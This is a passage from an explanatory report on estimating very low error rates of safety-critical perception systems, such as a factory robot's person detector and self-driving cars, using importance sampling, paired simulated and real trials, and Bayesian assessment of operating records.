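The enlarged region has a jagged edge, and its corners need many sampling distributions. To reduce their number, Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary around the region. In a simulation of one car following another, this cut the number of sampling centres from 5,644 to 42. Checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, while plain simulation would have taken an estimated 3.7 months.

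The guarantee holds only for systems that satisfy the monotonicity assumption, which is hard to defend for images. A worker in grey overalls in front of a grey machine may be harder to detect than one in black or white, so an error at one brightness does not imply errors at every darker one. Contrast might fit the assumption better, but somebody would have to identify every quantity that affects the network's errors and show that each one satisfies it. The method also assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, though Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to some other distributions.

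*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents a margin of error for importance sampling that is valid for a limited number of draws and can replace the usual large-sample approximation. For the robot's detector, though, plain simulation is probably the better source of a bound at 0.0001, because rendering for a few hours is easier than establishing the shape of every failure region.

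### Errors that weights cannot correct

Importance weights correct for how often the simulator generates a scene, but not for scenes it renders wrongly or never generates. If simulated dark overalls reflect more light than real ones, the detector may find every simulated worker and miss the real ones. If the simulator has no winter coats, weighting can't account for how the detector performs on workers who wear them.

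O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that their model of normal traffic is accurate. They trained the behaviour of the other drivers on highway recordings but chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. Every car started at between 10 and 20 metres per second (36 to 72 kilometres an hour), so the simulation could not produce a crash that requires a faster start.

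Feng and colleagues list six layers of a driving environment, including weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. Their test mainly covers two of these layers, the road layout and moving vehicles. They suggest using more data to add others.

Even a small error in the input model can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. In the first glare example, where errors occur only above 3.72, the error probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.00036 if the standard deviation in the real hall is 1.1 instead of 1. Running more simulations doesn't reduce uncertainty about the input model. Determining just the standard deviation to within 10 percent takes about 190 independent measurements of glare, assuming the distribution is exactly normal.

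The review *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that some studies report failure rates from simulation without any statistical evidence that those rates reflect real outcomes. An explicit model of the operating conditions, like Wiesbrock's, at least shows the assumed frequencies, so others can compare them with observations.

### Records that leave out the kind of error

Operating records can supply real frequencies and real errors, but often with little detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined records that count a classifier's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards. They use "fidelity" to mean this level of detail, not the realism of a simulator.

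One study used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how many further correct classifications an assessor needs after a single failure. If there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the assessor can tell one type of failure from another. In one example, the failure comes after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who knows its type needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95 percent confidence, while one who doesn't know the type appears to need about a thousandth as many.

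The less detailed record gives the more optimistic answer because the failure could be of a kind that even a good system sometimes makes. If the record shows a missed hazard, the assessor has to consider that a good system's failures might be almost all false alarms, which would make the missed hazard strong evidence of a bad system. To limit this possibility, the assessor needs a minimum rate for each type of failure. With a minimum only for the total failure rate, confidence falls to zero after one failure and never recovers.

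The effect is much smaller at the robot detector's target of 0.001. The assessor with the 90 percent prior needed about 7,660 images in total after one error of unknown type. If the error is known to be a missed person, and each type of error has a minimum rate of one in two million, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives about 9,270 images.

When records omit some failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the least favourable. A simulator can log the type of each simulated error, but the real records that determine the weights may still lack this information. Salako and Muhammad also assume that the recorded labels are correct.

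### Pairing simulated and real results

Testers can correct a simulator's bias by repeating some of the simulated scenes in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that handle objects. It averages the results of many simulated trials, then adds the average difference between real and simulated results in a smaller set of trials run both ways. For example, if a robot succeeds in 95 percent of simulated trials, but does 5 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation on the paired trials, the corrected estimate is 90 percent.

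This saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials needed for a given precision. The confidence interval is valid even with a poor simulator, provided the real scenes are independent draws from the conditions of interest. A poor simulator saves fewer trials, and Badithela and colleagues include a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a formula for the saving in a similar method, which they tested on driving and on a four-legged robot. With *n* pairs, *k* additional simulated results and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

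(1/*n*) × (1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × the variance of a single real result.

With unlimited simulation, the number of real examples needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25 percent, about as much as Badithela and colleagues achieved, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81 percent.

Even with this saving, measuring an error rate of 0.0001 takes a very large sample. Measuring it to within 10 percent takes 3.84 million real images without simulation, about 2.9 million with a correlation of 0.5, and 730,000 with a correlation of 0.9. If simulated and real errors are equally common, a correlation of 0.9 means that 90 percent of the detector's real errors also occur in the matching simulated scenes. Testers first need a collection of real errors to check this. Luo and colleagues estimate average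 performance and state that measuring rare extremes is a separate task.

### How many real examples the simulator needs

Suppose the testers run enough plain simulation to know the simulated error rate almost exactly. They then photograph real scenes at random, rebuild each one in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. The real error rate can exceed the simulated one by at most the share of scenes that the detector gets right in simulation but wrong in reality, so the testers need to bound that share to bound the real error rate.

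If the simulated error rate is zero, the share can be as high as 0.0001. Showing that it is no higher takes 29,956 real scenes without such an error, as many as testing the detector directly. If the simulated rate is 0.00005, the share can be at most 0.00005, and the number of scenes needed doubles.

| What the labelled real images have to show, at 95 percent statistical confidence | Real images |
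|---|---|
| Real error rate at most 0.0001, without simulation | 29,956 |
| Errors missed by the simulator at most 0.0001, with none found | 29,956 |
| Errors missed by the simulator at most 0.00005, with none found | 59,914 |
| Difference between real and simulated error rates, to within 0.00005 | about 154,000 |

The last row assumes that both error rates are 0.0001 and that half of the real errors also occur in simulation. If none do, the number doubles to about 307,000. Simulation therefore cannot replace the real test at this level without an assumption about how its errors relate to real ones.

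One such assumption is that the ratio between real and simulated error rates is the same in easy scenes as in hard ones. The testers could then measure the ratio in scenes where the detector is wrong 10 percent of the time, which takes about 860 real images for a margin of 20 percent. If real errors were 1.5 times as common as simulated ones, a simulated error rate of 0.00005 in the top band would imply a real rate of about 0.000075. But errors in the top band may have different causes, as they may when a calibration curve is extended beyond its data.

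With simulation, testers need far fewer real images to find a fault than to rule one out. If the detector misses a worker in dark overalls beside a particular machine in simulation, the testers can stage that scene in the hall. A single real image that the detector misses shows that the fault exists, whereas finding it by random sampling might take 10,000 images. How much the fault adds to the error rate still depends on how often that scene occurs.
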